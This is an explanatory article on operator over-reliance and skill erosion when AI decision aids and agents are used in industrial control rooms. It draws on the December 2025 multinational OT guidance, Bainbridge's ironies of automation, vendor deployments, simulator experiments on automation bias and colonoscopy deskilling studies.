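# Operator over-reliance and skill loss when AI is used in industrial control

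## What did the December 2025 guidance warn about?

Power plants, waterworks, refineries and factories depend on operators, who watch and control the physical process, usually from a control room. Companies have begun to give operators artificial intelligence (AI) that forecasts faults, recommends actions or adjusts the equipment itself. Operators may then trust the AI more than its accuracy warrants (over-reliance) or lose their own abilities through lack of practice (skill erosion, which researchers also call deskilling or skill decay). Both risks matter most at manual takeover, when the AI fails or someone switches it off and the operator has to resume control.

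On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries warned that people who rely on AI may miss a danger because the AI failed to detect it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The warnings appear in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work. Their partners were the US National Security Agency's AI Security Center, the FBI, and the national cyber security bodies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These warnings are a small part of the 25-page document, which deals mostly with data security, vendors and testing.

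### How operators run a plant

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, turbines and breakers. The agencies use a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that also includes building management, fire control and door-access systems.

Control loops handle most of the minute-by-minute work in a plant. In a tank that should stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the target, which engineers call the setpoint, and opens the outlet valve a little if the level is too high. Then the cycle repeats. A large plant has hundreds or more of these loops, and they worked for decades without machine learning.

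Sometimes a control loop cannot hold its target, for example because a pump has failed or a valve has stuck. When a reading crosses a preset limit, an alarm alerts the operator. Alarms should come early enough for the operator to act before safety is at stake, and many plants have a separate safety system that shuts the process down if nobody acts. Amit Jain, a process control engineer at the oil company Chevron, explained in Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* (2025) that the response to an alarm depends heavily on the operator's knowledge and experience. Operators who have seen an alarm before generally know what to do, while others must first work out the cause.

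On a normal shift, an operator mostly watches trends, occasionally changes a setpoint, and talks to staff out in the plant. In a talk covered by Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Colin Hams of Honeywell, a large maker of control systems, described how this work changes during a startup or an abnormal event. Hams said an operator can supervise hundreds of variables while the process is steady, but can actively follow only three to five in those periods, when manual interventions can rise from a few an hour to hundreds. Hams was presenting a product meant to relieve this problem, so the figures are best read as a vendor's rough estimates.

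### Where AI enters

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard way of sorting a company's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process, to show where AI fits.

| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Data for training models |
| 1: Local controllers | The computers that run control loops | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
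| 2: Local supervision | Operator screens and control systems for one process or line | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of plant data |

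AI near the equipment is typically a predictive model, which learns from past sensor data to forecast a value or classify a condition. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are typically used in the business layers, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Operators mainly encounter AI as alerts or recommendations at Levels 2 and 3, between the equipment and the business layers. Software that diagnoses a fault or recommends an action for a person to accept or reject is a decision aid, even if it doesn't use machine learning.

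Chevron's alarm guidance, which it developed with Honeywell, is a decision aid of this sort. It was meant to draw on five to ten years of records of what operators did after each alarm and whether it worked. Machine learning alone produced what Jain called "a lot of hallucinations". Several things happen at once in a refinery, so an operator who closes a valve just after an alarm may be reacting to something else, and the model could not distinguish the two cases. The engineers therefore built a knowledge graph, a map of how equipment, controls and safety procedures connect, and combined it with the learned patterns. People at Chevron check each recommended response before it goes live in the operator's ordinary console, rather than on a separate screen.

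TotalEnergies tested one such aid, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The pilot covered a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil residue with heat. According to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), the software predicted dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Such dips can trip a compressor and shut down the plant. Another model, which predicted when the coker's drums would fill, reached 75% accuracy, but the refinery dropped it because drum switching also depended on conditions the model did not cover. The pilot also added alarm guidance to more than 300 coker tags (named signals in the control system), which proved most valuable to new operators.

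It is hard to say how much operators have come to depend on any of this. Thomas Klein, the process control engineer who presented the Port Arthur results, reported that operators had acted on at least two of the steam alerts since the model was installed. Klein also thought some users might expect AI to let them "put their feet up", and advised against it because a real unit has problems every day. Honeywell put the assistant on general sale in March (Honeywell, 2026).

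### From advice to action

A decision aid leaves the last step to a person, while an AI agent, as the agencies define it, can also start actions on its own. Their table places agents in the business layers, but some were already working much closer to the equipment. Five weeks before the guidance came out, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese control-system maker, announced that several AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* says that Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and tied them into the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The results reported in Cook (2025) include 10–15% less use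 of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas), about 5% less use of power, and less manual intervention by operators. Less manual intervention benefits the plant owner, but it also gives operators less practice.

Honeywell followed in 2026. Borouge, a petrochemical company, announced in January that it had completed a proof of concept for AI-run operations at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, the platform demonstrated there, and planned to sell it from the third quarter. Its agents act on the operator's behalf when the process behaves abnormally. One looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted within their permitted range, where ordinary alarms do not catch them. The system can automatically replace the bad reading with a calculated value.

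The platform also brings a small language model down to Level 3, where it turns a plant's written procedures into automated instructions for responding to upsets. Hams stressed that the model does this in advance and generates nothing while the plant is running, and that the plant's own experts verify every situation before operators can use it.

Honeywell, the vendor, says the product is meant to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's as experienced operators retire, and to widen each operator's responsibilities. It reports no test of how those operators would manage if the agents stopped.

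Other companies are keeping people involved in decisions, at least for now. In September 2026 ControlRooms, a Texas software firm, launched agents that detect problems early in chemical and energy plants and help staff resolve them. In October Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, a similar platform for buildings, with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said the autonomous mode was not yet open and that people would probably stay in the loop for two to three years, after which each customer would decide when to switch (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

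The platform's first task at the test site, the headquarters of the chipmaker Nvidia, was sorting alarms. Venkatarayalu estimated that 90–95% of the security and access system's alarms had been false, with eight or nine people a shift clearing them. Operators can open any alarm the AI has classified and mark whether they agree, which is a safeguard as long as they keep doing it.

### The warning itself

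CISA and ASD's ACSC set out ten risks of AI in OT, and one of them, "AI Dependency," covers two separate harms. Operators can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and they can lose valuable skills for operating equipment manually or without the AI. Even a fully skilled operator can overlook a leak on the first day with a new system because the system raised no alert. Lost manual skill may go unnoticed for as long as the AI keeps working.

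Automation bias means letting an aid's advice displace other evidence. One form is missing what the aid does not flag, and the other is following advice that is wrong. The dependency entry leaves out the second, although the agencies come close to it under "Reliability", where they warn that AI can fabricate plausible but false information and pass it to operators. For this reason they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This wording is unusually firm for a document that mostly uses "may" and "can".

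A short section on educating staff expands on the dependency entry. The agencies write that relying too much on automation can reduce human oversight and situation awareness, which is knowing the current state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. Under "Dependency Risks and Skill Erosion", they warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need during AI failures or system outages. Under "Skill Gaps", they warn that staff may misread AI outputs and act wrongly, or may lack the expertise to troubleshoot a malfunctioning AI system. Neither item quite covers the newcomer in Honeywell's pitch, who starts work with the AI already installed and has not learned the manual skills.

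The dependency entry refers readers only to that section on education, but remedies that bear on the problem appear throughout the document:

- Train OT staff in the basics of AI, so that they can interpret its outputs and keep their operating competence alongside it.
- Teach them to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong.
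- Write clear procedures for operations, interventions and incidents, including those that involve AI.
- Have operators ask for AI outputs that come with a clear account of how the system reached them.
- Keep a human in the loop, especially for critical actions, and limit AI's active control of equipment without one. The agencies add that human oversight "maintains human training, which is critical in an emergency".
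- Build in a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when to use it.

The agencies state that the guidance imposes no requirements and that all actions taken under it are voluntary. They also gave skill loss little prominence when they publicised it. The NSA (2025) press release lists six key mitigations, including human involvement in critical decisions and fail-safe mechanisms, but does not mention manual skills or practice.

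The agencies report no measurements of skill loss and give no examples of plants where it has happened. They ask plant owners to maintain operators' competence but don't suggest how many hours of manual running that takes, how often to hold drills, or how to test whether an operator could still take over. Their worked example, about a fictional company considering AI to predict generator failures, includes numerical targets for 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, but no numerical targets for the people who run the generator.

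The three items in the reference list are a blog post on network access to industrial control systems, a presentation on a functional safety standard, and a web page about language model settings. The footnotes and further reading add security guidance, technical standards and a US statute. The agencies cite no research from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, although the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same danger in 1983.

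## Why can automation weaken the person who must take over?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) addresses this question mainly for process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In her account, designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, often with little support. Operators must also monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that losing the ordinary work makes operators worse at both monitoring and taking over.

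### Taking over

Steadying a disturbed process takes manual skill. Bainbridge gives the example of a step change, in which an operator moves the process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the process swing back and forth around the target.

Skilled operators differ from beginners largely in how well they judge how far to move a control and when. Suppose a heater takes several minutes to respond to its steam valve. An operator who knows the delay opens the valve by about the right amount and waits. One who is out of practice opens the valve, sees nothing happen, opens it further and then has to close it again when the temperature overshoots. Skills like this fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching the automation may perform like a beginner.

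Poor control also makes the fault harder to find. When a reading swings, an unpractised operator can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or the last correction was wrong. Each further correction adds work. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so Bainbridge thought they would need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, compared Bainbridge's argument with later accidents. In one, a cruise ship's senior officers had put unsuitable settings into the automated navigation system and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship turning too sharply, switched to manual steering and set off a series of widening swings. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were hurt. The swings closely resemble the oscillation Bainbridge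 described, but the mate also didn't know about the settings, so lost skill may not have been the main cause.

Operators also need to understand how the process behaves in order to find faults and work out responses to unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge argued that people develop this understanding only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute.

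The operator also needs a current picture of the process, which consists mostly of conclusions already drawn, such as what a temperature will do next and what action it will require. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who must act quickly after an alarm has to rely on a much less complete one.

The first people to monitor automated plants had often run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A veteran's successful takeover is therefore weak evidence of how a newcomer would do. The warning applies directly to the newcomers in Honeywell's plan.

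### Monitoring

Bainbridge's separate argument about monitoring would apply even to an operator whose skills were intact. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

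Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines. The autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew had to make sense of a problem that the autopilot had been masking before they could recover control and land.

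Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, because a computer can apply precise criteria to more variables, and do it faster, than a person can follow. Bainbridge concluded that operators cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If the plant owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

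### Four problems that need different tests

People often confuse four problems that develop at different speeds: losing track of the situation, deferring to an aid, losing competence and becoming complacent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes the first three. The time scales below are rough and don't come from measurements in plants.

| Problem | What goes wrong | How fast it can arise | What would reveal it |
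|---|---|---|---|
| Automation complacency | The operator checks too little | Within a shift, and increasingly over months without trouble | Records of what the operator checks, or a planted fault that raises no alarm |
| Automation bias | The aid's advice or silence displaces other evidence | Immediately, even on the first day | Cases where the aid is wrong, compared with the same cases without it |
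| Lost situation awareness | The operator doesn't know the state of the process or what comes next | Within minutes | Pausing a simulator to ask about current values and what will happen next |
| Skill erosion | The operator can no longer do the task well, even when alert and informed | Over months or years | A run without the aid, after time to study the process, compared with earlier results |

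Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Experts are also prone to automation bias, and Gan and Gan cite the same review as showing that training and instructions have not prevented this bias.

Asking operators whether they know what is going on is a poor test of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, reports in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that a meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it.

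Researchers also dispute whether more automation reduces situation awareness in real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that it rose with automation among licensed nuclear crews in a simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study had measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps in routine work but makes failures worse.)

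Besides masking skill erosion, automation can hide skills that were weak to begin with. Strauch adds this possibility to Bainbridge's list. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed qualifying flight tests twice before passing, and usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. The autopilot did not control airspeed, and the captain let the airspeed fall too low.

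A 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, shows why it matters which problem is involved. Alarms went off in the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours operators attributed them to a gap in the flow of liquid inside the pipe. Twice they ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons, and the cleanup cost over $1 billion.

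The operators responded to the alarms and called in supervisors, who also got the diagnosis wrong, so complacency is a poor explanation. They also had far longer than the half hour or so it might take to build a picture of the process, but they misinterpreted the alarms. Strauch links this to Bainbridge's point that a supervisor who hasn't kept up the relevant knowledge can't take over either. But Strauch doesn't show that these people had ever been better at this diagnosis, and also mentions simulator training that had become routine and a breakdown in teamwork. The accident is good evidence that the team's diagnostic skill was inadequate, but much weaker evidence that automation had eroded it.

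### An invented example

Suppose a decision aid gives an operator five recommendations a shift, and one in every 1,000 is wrong. That averages about one error every 200 shifts, or roughly a working year. If the errors are random, the operator has a 37% chance of receiving no wrong recommendations in that time.

If a proper check takes five minutes, the operator will spend about 83 hours checking for each error the aid makes. Nearly every check will confirm that the aid was right. Skipping the checks saves 25 minutes a shift and will usually cause no visible problem for months. An operator could gradually stop checking without ever deciding to trust the aid completely.

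The loss of practice is just as large. Over those 200 shifts, an operator who accepts every recommendation works through none of the roughly 1,000 problems they would have worked through without the aid. Carefully checking recommendations keeps up some skill, but it is different practice because the operator sees a proposed answer before thinking about the problem.

Now suppose the plant owner installs an aid that is wrong once in 10,000 recommendations. If the operator used to catch nine out of ten of the old aid's errors and now catches none, as many errors will get through as before. If the operator still catches any, the plant is better off, at least while the aid is working. But if the aid is out of service for five shifts, the operator will face about 25 problems alone, probably with less recent practice than before.

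Gan and Gan describe a similar trade-off in a mathematical model of an organization that checks work for errors. While the automated checker works, the organization catches 99.3% of errors with a better checker and 86.8% with a worse one. When the checker first fails, the organization catches only 21.5% if it had the better checker, compared with 75.0% if it had the worse one, because with the better checker it had stopped paying for routine practice. It then starts rebuilding skill, and the gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods of the model.

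These figures are illustrative and the model is not about industrial plants, but it shows that skill can fall without anyone being careless. The organization in the model foresees the loss and accepts it because maintaining skill does not seem worth the cost while the checker works.

### What machine learning changes

Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. Endsley argues that Bainbridge's original concerns still apply in full, because they arise from the change in the person's job. An operator who hasn't adjusted a steam valve for three years will be out of practice whether fixed rules or a neural network made the adjustments. Machine learning also doesn't shorten the time a person needs to build a picture of the process.

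The biggest change AI brings is probably that it can take over diagnosis. Bainbridge had already noted that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent". Decision aids such as Chevron's alarm guidance now offer such advice during ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite research in which cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same is true in control rooms, AI may take away practice in the skills that fade fastest.

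Learned models can also become less accurate in ways that operators don't expect. Some continue to learn during use, so an operator's sense of when to trust them can go out of date. Freezing the model prevents this, but equipment wear or varying raw materials may still create conditions it wasn't trained on. Errors may then cluster, so an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations on average could be right for ten months and then wrong several times in a week.

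The errors may also be harder to spot. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model can present a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. Endsley points out that such answers often leave out cues people use to judge information, such as its source or signs of conflicting data. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that supports it, so their review is less independent than it seems.

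*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that AI can still improve safety as an adviser or auditor, because its errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. Suppose a person and an AI each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred, but if the person defers to the AI, the pair will still miss one in ten. The paper calls uncritical deference to wrong outputs part of the most dangerous situation. An AI that checks a diagnosis the operator has already made should therefore preserve more of the benefit than one that gives its answer first.

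AI agents strengthen Bainbridge's argument about real-time checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce more material than people can meaningfully review, and that repeated requests for approval lead users to stop paying close attention. Much of their evidence comes from software development. An agent that adjusts one well-understood process may produce far less to review, but operators would still have to judge decisions they had no part in making.

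Machine learning may also ease some of the problems Bainbridge described. Software that checks for frozen or drifting sensors, as one of Honeywell's agents does, can keep monitoring long after a person's attention would fade. Better automation may make a plant safer overall even if its operators become less skilled. Strauch notes that accidents have become less frequent in aviation, refineries and nuclear power, and lists more reliable hardware and software among the likely reasons, along with better procedures, oversight and training.

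Switching off the AI would not immediately restore operators' lost skills. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organizations may wrongly expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, when they may be short of skilled staff and practical knowledge. Veterans might recover their skills with practice, but operators who have only worked with the AI would be learning them for the first time.

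## What have studies measured?

Researchers have mostly measured over-reliance by giving students a decision aid in a simulated plant and observing what they did when the aid was wrong. Skill loss takes longer to appear, and most of the longer-term evidence comes from aviation and medicine.

### One wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself until a fault, such as a valve sticking open, set off an alarm. The participant then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. None of the students knew the simulator beforehand, and they spent a 4.5-hour session learning it.

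A group of 14 participants worked without an aid. The simplest aid named the fault, a fuller one also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the whole repair once the participant confirmed the diagnosis. (The paper calls this last version "AI support", where "AI" stands for action implementation, not artificial intelligence.) The test session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aided groups had their aid in the middle three.

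The share of correct diagnoses rose from 81–86% to about 100% among people with an aid, and from 87% to about 91% among those without one. People with an aid also worked faster and reported a lower workload.

The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was imperfect and that they should check every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 participants who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, with the share in each group ranging from 36% to 50%. Thirteen of the 14 unaided participants diagnosed the same fault correctly.

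Even counting the aid's error, the aided groups got roughly 2% of those 19 faults wrong, compared with about 9% for the unaided group. The aid removed scattered individual errors but introduced one that many people made, so whether a plant owner should welcome it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

The simulator hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, so its records showed which readings each participant had checked. Of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it did not. The participants who missed it seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in, as Bainbridge said of operators who keep a log.

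In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation on 88 students who used the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation straight after the participant had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven people had accepted it. Six of them hadn't checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. An audit of which screens operators open would therefore have found nothing wrong with five of the eleven.

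Half of the 88 participants had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. The earlier mistake was at most a couple of hours old, so the experiment can't show how long its effect lasts. There was also no sign of complacency building up, since people who had seen 20 correct diagnoses did no worse than people who had seen five. But 20 correct diagnoses is a short run compared with months of reliable service in a plant.

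The share of people who follow wrong advice varies too much between studies to predict the share in a control room. In two earlier studies with much the same task, it was 21% and 75%. The effect also appears in pilots and physicians, not only in students. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. An aid improved their decisions when it was accurate, but when it was inaccurate they did worse than pilots without one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that even physicians trained in AI literacy followed a model's wrong advice.

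### An AI aid in a simulated chemical plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used a setting closer to an industrial control room. Its 48 volunteers, mostly students, worked in a simulator of a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Twenty-five had an AI decision aid and 23 did not.

The aid is built on an influence diagram, a map of how readings, faults and possible actions affect one another. Each link has probabilities, and each bad outcome has a cost, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion. The aid predicts outcomes up to ten minutes ahead and recommends the action with the best expected result. The diagram works in ranges, so the aid might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, then calculates an exact value, such as 5.6. The aid discards that value if it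 falls outside the range.

Everyone faced the same three problems. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup was slow to start. The third was a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor and that only a field operator could repair.

The aid made people much faster at the two tank problems. In the first, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual after an average of 107 seconds with the aid and 276 seconds without it. In the second, the averages were 63 seconds with the aid and 267 without it. On the reactor problem, none of the performance differences was statistically significant.

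The researchers measured situation awareness by questioning participants during the run and by asking them to rate their own awareness afterwards. Participants with the aid scored lower on the questions, but the groups' self-ratings did not differ. This fits Endsley's finding that people judge their own awareness poorly. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly, although participants with the aid were less frustrated. The abstract says the aid can reduce cognitive workload, which is more than the overall ratings support.

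Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance may explain the lower awareness. The experiment can't confirm this, because they describe no trial in which the aid was set up to give wrong advice. On the nitrogen problem, the aid first identified the control valve as the cause, then revised its diagnosis ten seconds later when the flow had not recovered. On the reactor problem, its first suggestion didn't work, and it then told the operator to call the supervisor. But it never kept a wrong diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Perhaps people who are given the answer look at less, and this caused them no visible harm in these runs.

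*Managing the unexpected*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), compares four kinds of support on the same simulator, using data from 87 of 92 recruits. The groups with and without the AI aid closely match those in the earlier paper, so the two studies probably share participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The aid again helped with both tank problems. In the reactor problem, which set off a flood of alarms, people with the aid acknowledged more alarms but did no better on the other measures.

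The researchers fitted two statistical models to the results, and for the reactor problem the models disagree about which support worked best:

| Support | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, alarms not prioritized | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritized alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritized alarms | 36% | 43% |
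| On-screen procedures, prioritized alarms and AI aid | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other. A direct comparison of failure rates with and without the aid found no significant difference, but with 21 people in each of those two groups, it could have detected only a large one. The data do suggest that the aid helped least in the hardest situation.

Amazu and colleagues also checked whether awareness predicted failure. Participants' ratings of their own awareness did, but their scores on the live questions added too little to stay in the model. This weakens the case for reading the lower live scores as a danger sign. However, participants rated themselves after each scenario and may have given lower ratings because they had just failed.

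A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which professional control-room operators worked with a language-model aid. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) enlisted operators from a nuclear plant where each reactor operator runs two reactor modules. They rated their workload and awareness after simulated scenarios. The ratings were for a method that uses language models to generate data on human reliability, and the paper reports no test of an AI adviser.

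### Lost skill and missed practice

In the last block of Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, everyone went back to working by hand, which made it a small test of manual takeover. The researchers measured how long oxygen stayed out of range during a fault. Compared with the first block, people did considerably better if their aid had left the repairs to them and slightly worse if it had done the repairs for them.

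The researchers call these indications weak. The difference was statistically significant when they pooled the two less automated groups and compared them with the most automated one. No group showed a loss in unaided diagnosis, which became faster.

All the participants were beginners who had used the aid for about two hours, so they had little skill to lose. The result is better evidence of missed practice than of skill loss, because the most automated group did not improve the way the others did from doing the work. It is therefore more relevant to newcomers who start with the AI already installed than to veterans. Manzey and colleagues think the effect could be larger in real workplaces, where it would develop over months and years.

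Pilots show nearly the opposite pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Casner and colleagues (2014) found automation left pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand largely intact, but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more.

The two results can both be right. The students kept practising diagnosis, because they opened more than 90% of the readings needed to check the aid's answers. The most automated aid took over manual control, which they had barely learned. Pilots learn to fly by hand long before they spend years supervising an autopilot, and may then get little practice at thinking through a failure. If this explanation holds, operators lose, or never gain, the skills that automation takes over, and well-learned physical skills last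 longest. A takeover drill that only tests whether experienced operators can still control a valve by hand could then miss a greater loss of diagnostic skill.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known field evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. Doctors there still did some colonoscopies without it. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after.

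The comparison covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop of this size within three months would be much faster than the loss of skill Bainbridge had in mind, which raises the question of whether the doctors had lost an ability or were just paying less attention when the AI was off.

Critics doubt that the AI caused the drop at all. Margondai and colleagues list the main published objections:

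- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds.
- The study did not report withdrawal times, meaning how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel. Hurried examinations could produce the same drop.
- Nineteen doctors is a small group.
- The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to square with a real loss of skill.

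In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone. The researchers were surprised that detection rates fell most in the centres where they had started highest. Chance could explain some of this, because a centre that has an unusually good quarter will tend to have a more ordinary one next.

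A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% once it was gone. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI was no different from the rate before it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, with no significant change.

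Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is removed. That would be good news for plants, but the trial only weakly supports it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Their results are also compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, and such a fall would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

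The results for the less experienced doctors are even harder to interpret. These doctors were learning throughout, and the last phase came on average about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues discuss, saw no decline in unaided detection over three years, but improvement could have hidden a loss there too.

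Together, the colonoscopy studies make it plausible that AI erodes skill, but they don't establish it. Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is marking polyps, which suggests a possible mechanism. Doctors who get into the habit of waiting for the marker could detect fewer polyps as soon as the AI is off, though the habit could disappear just as quickly.

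### How much carries over to plants

In studies using quite different tasks, students, pilots and doctors sometimes accepted a wrong diagnosis while the evidence against it was on the screen. This finding is the most likely to carry over to industrial operators. It is unknown how often licensed or long-serving operators would make this mistake. They know their process far better than a student knows a simulator after one day, so they should find a false diagnosis easier to spot. They also work with colleagues and supervisors who may catch the mistake, although in the Marshall pipeline spill the supervisors got it wrong too.

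Other differences probably make people perform better in the laboratory than they would in a plant. Manzey and colleagues' participants dealt with a fault about every seven minutes and knew to expect more. An operator may see nothing serious for weeks, and Bainbridge's argument about attention applies most strongly to these quiet periods. The students also had only the simulator's few readings to check, while an operator supervises hundreds of variables.

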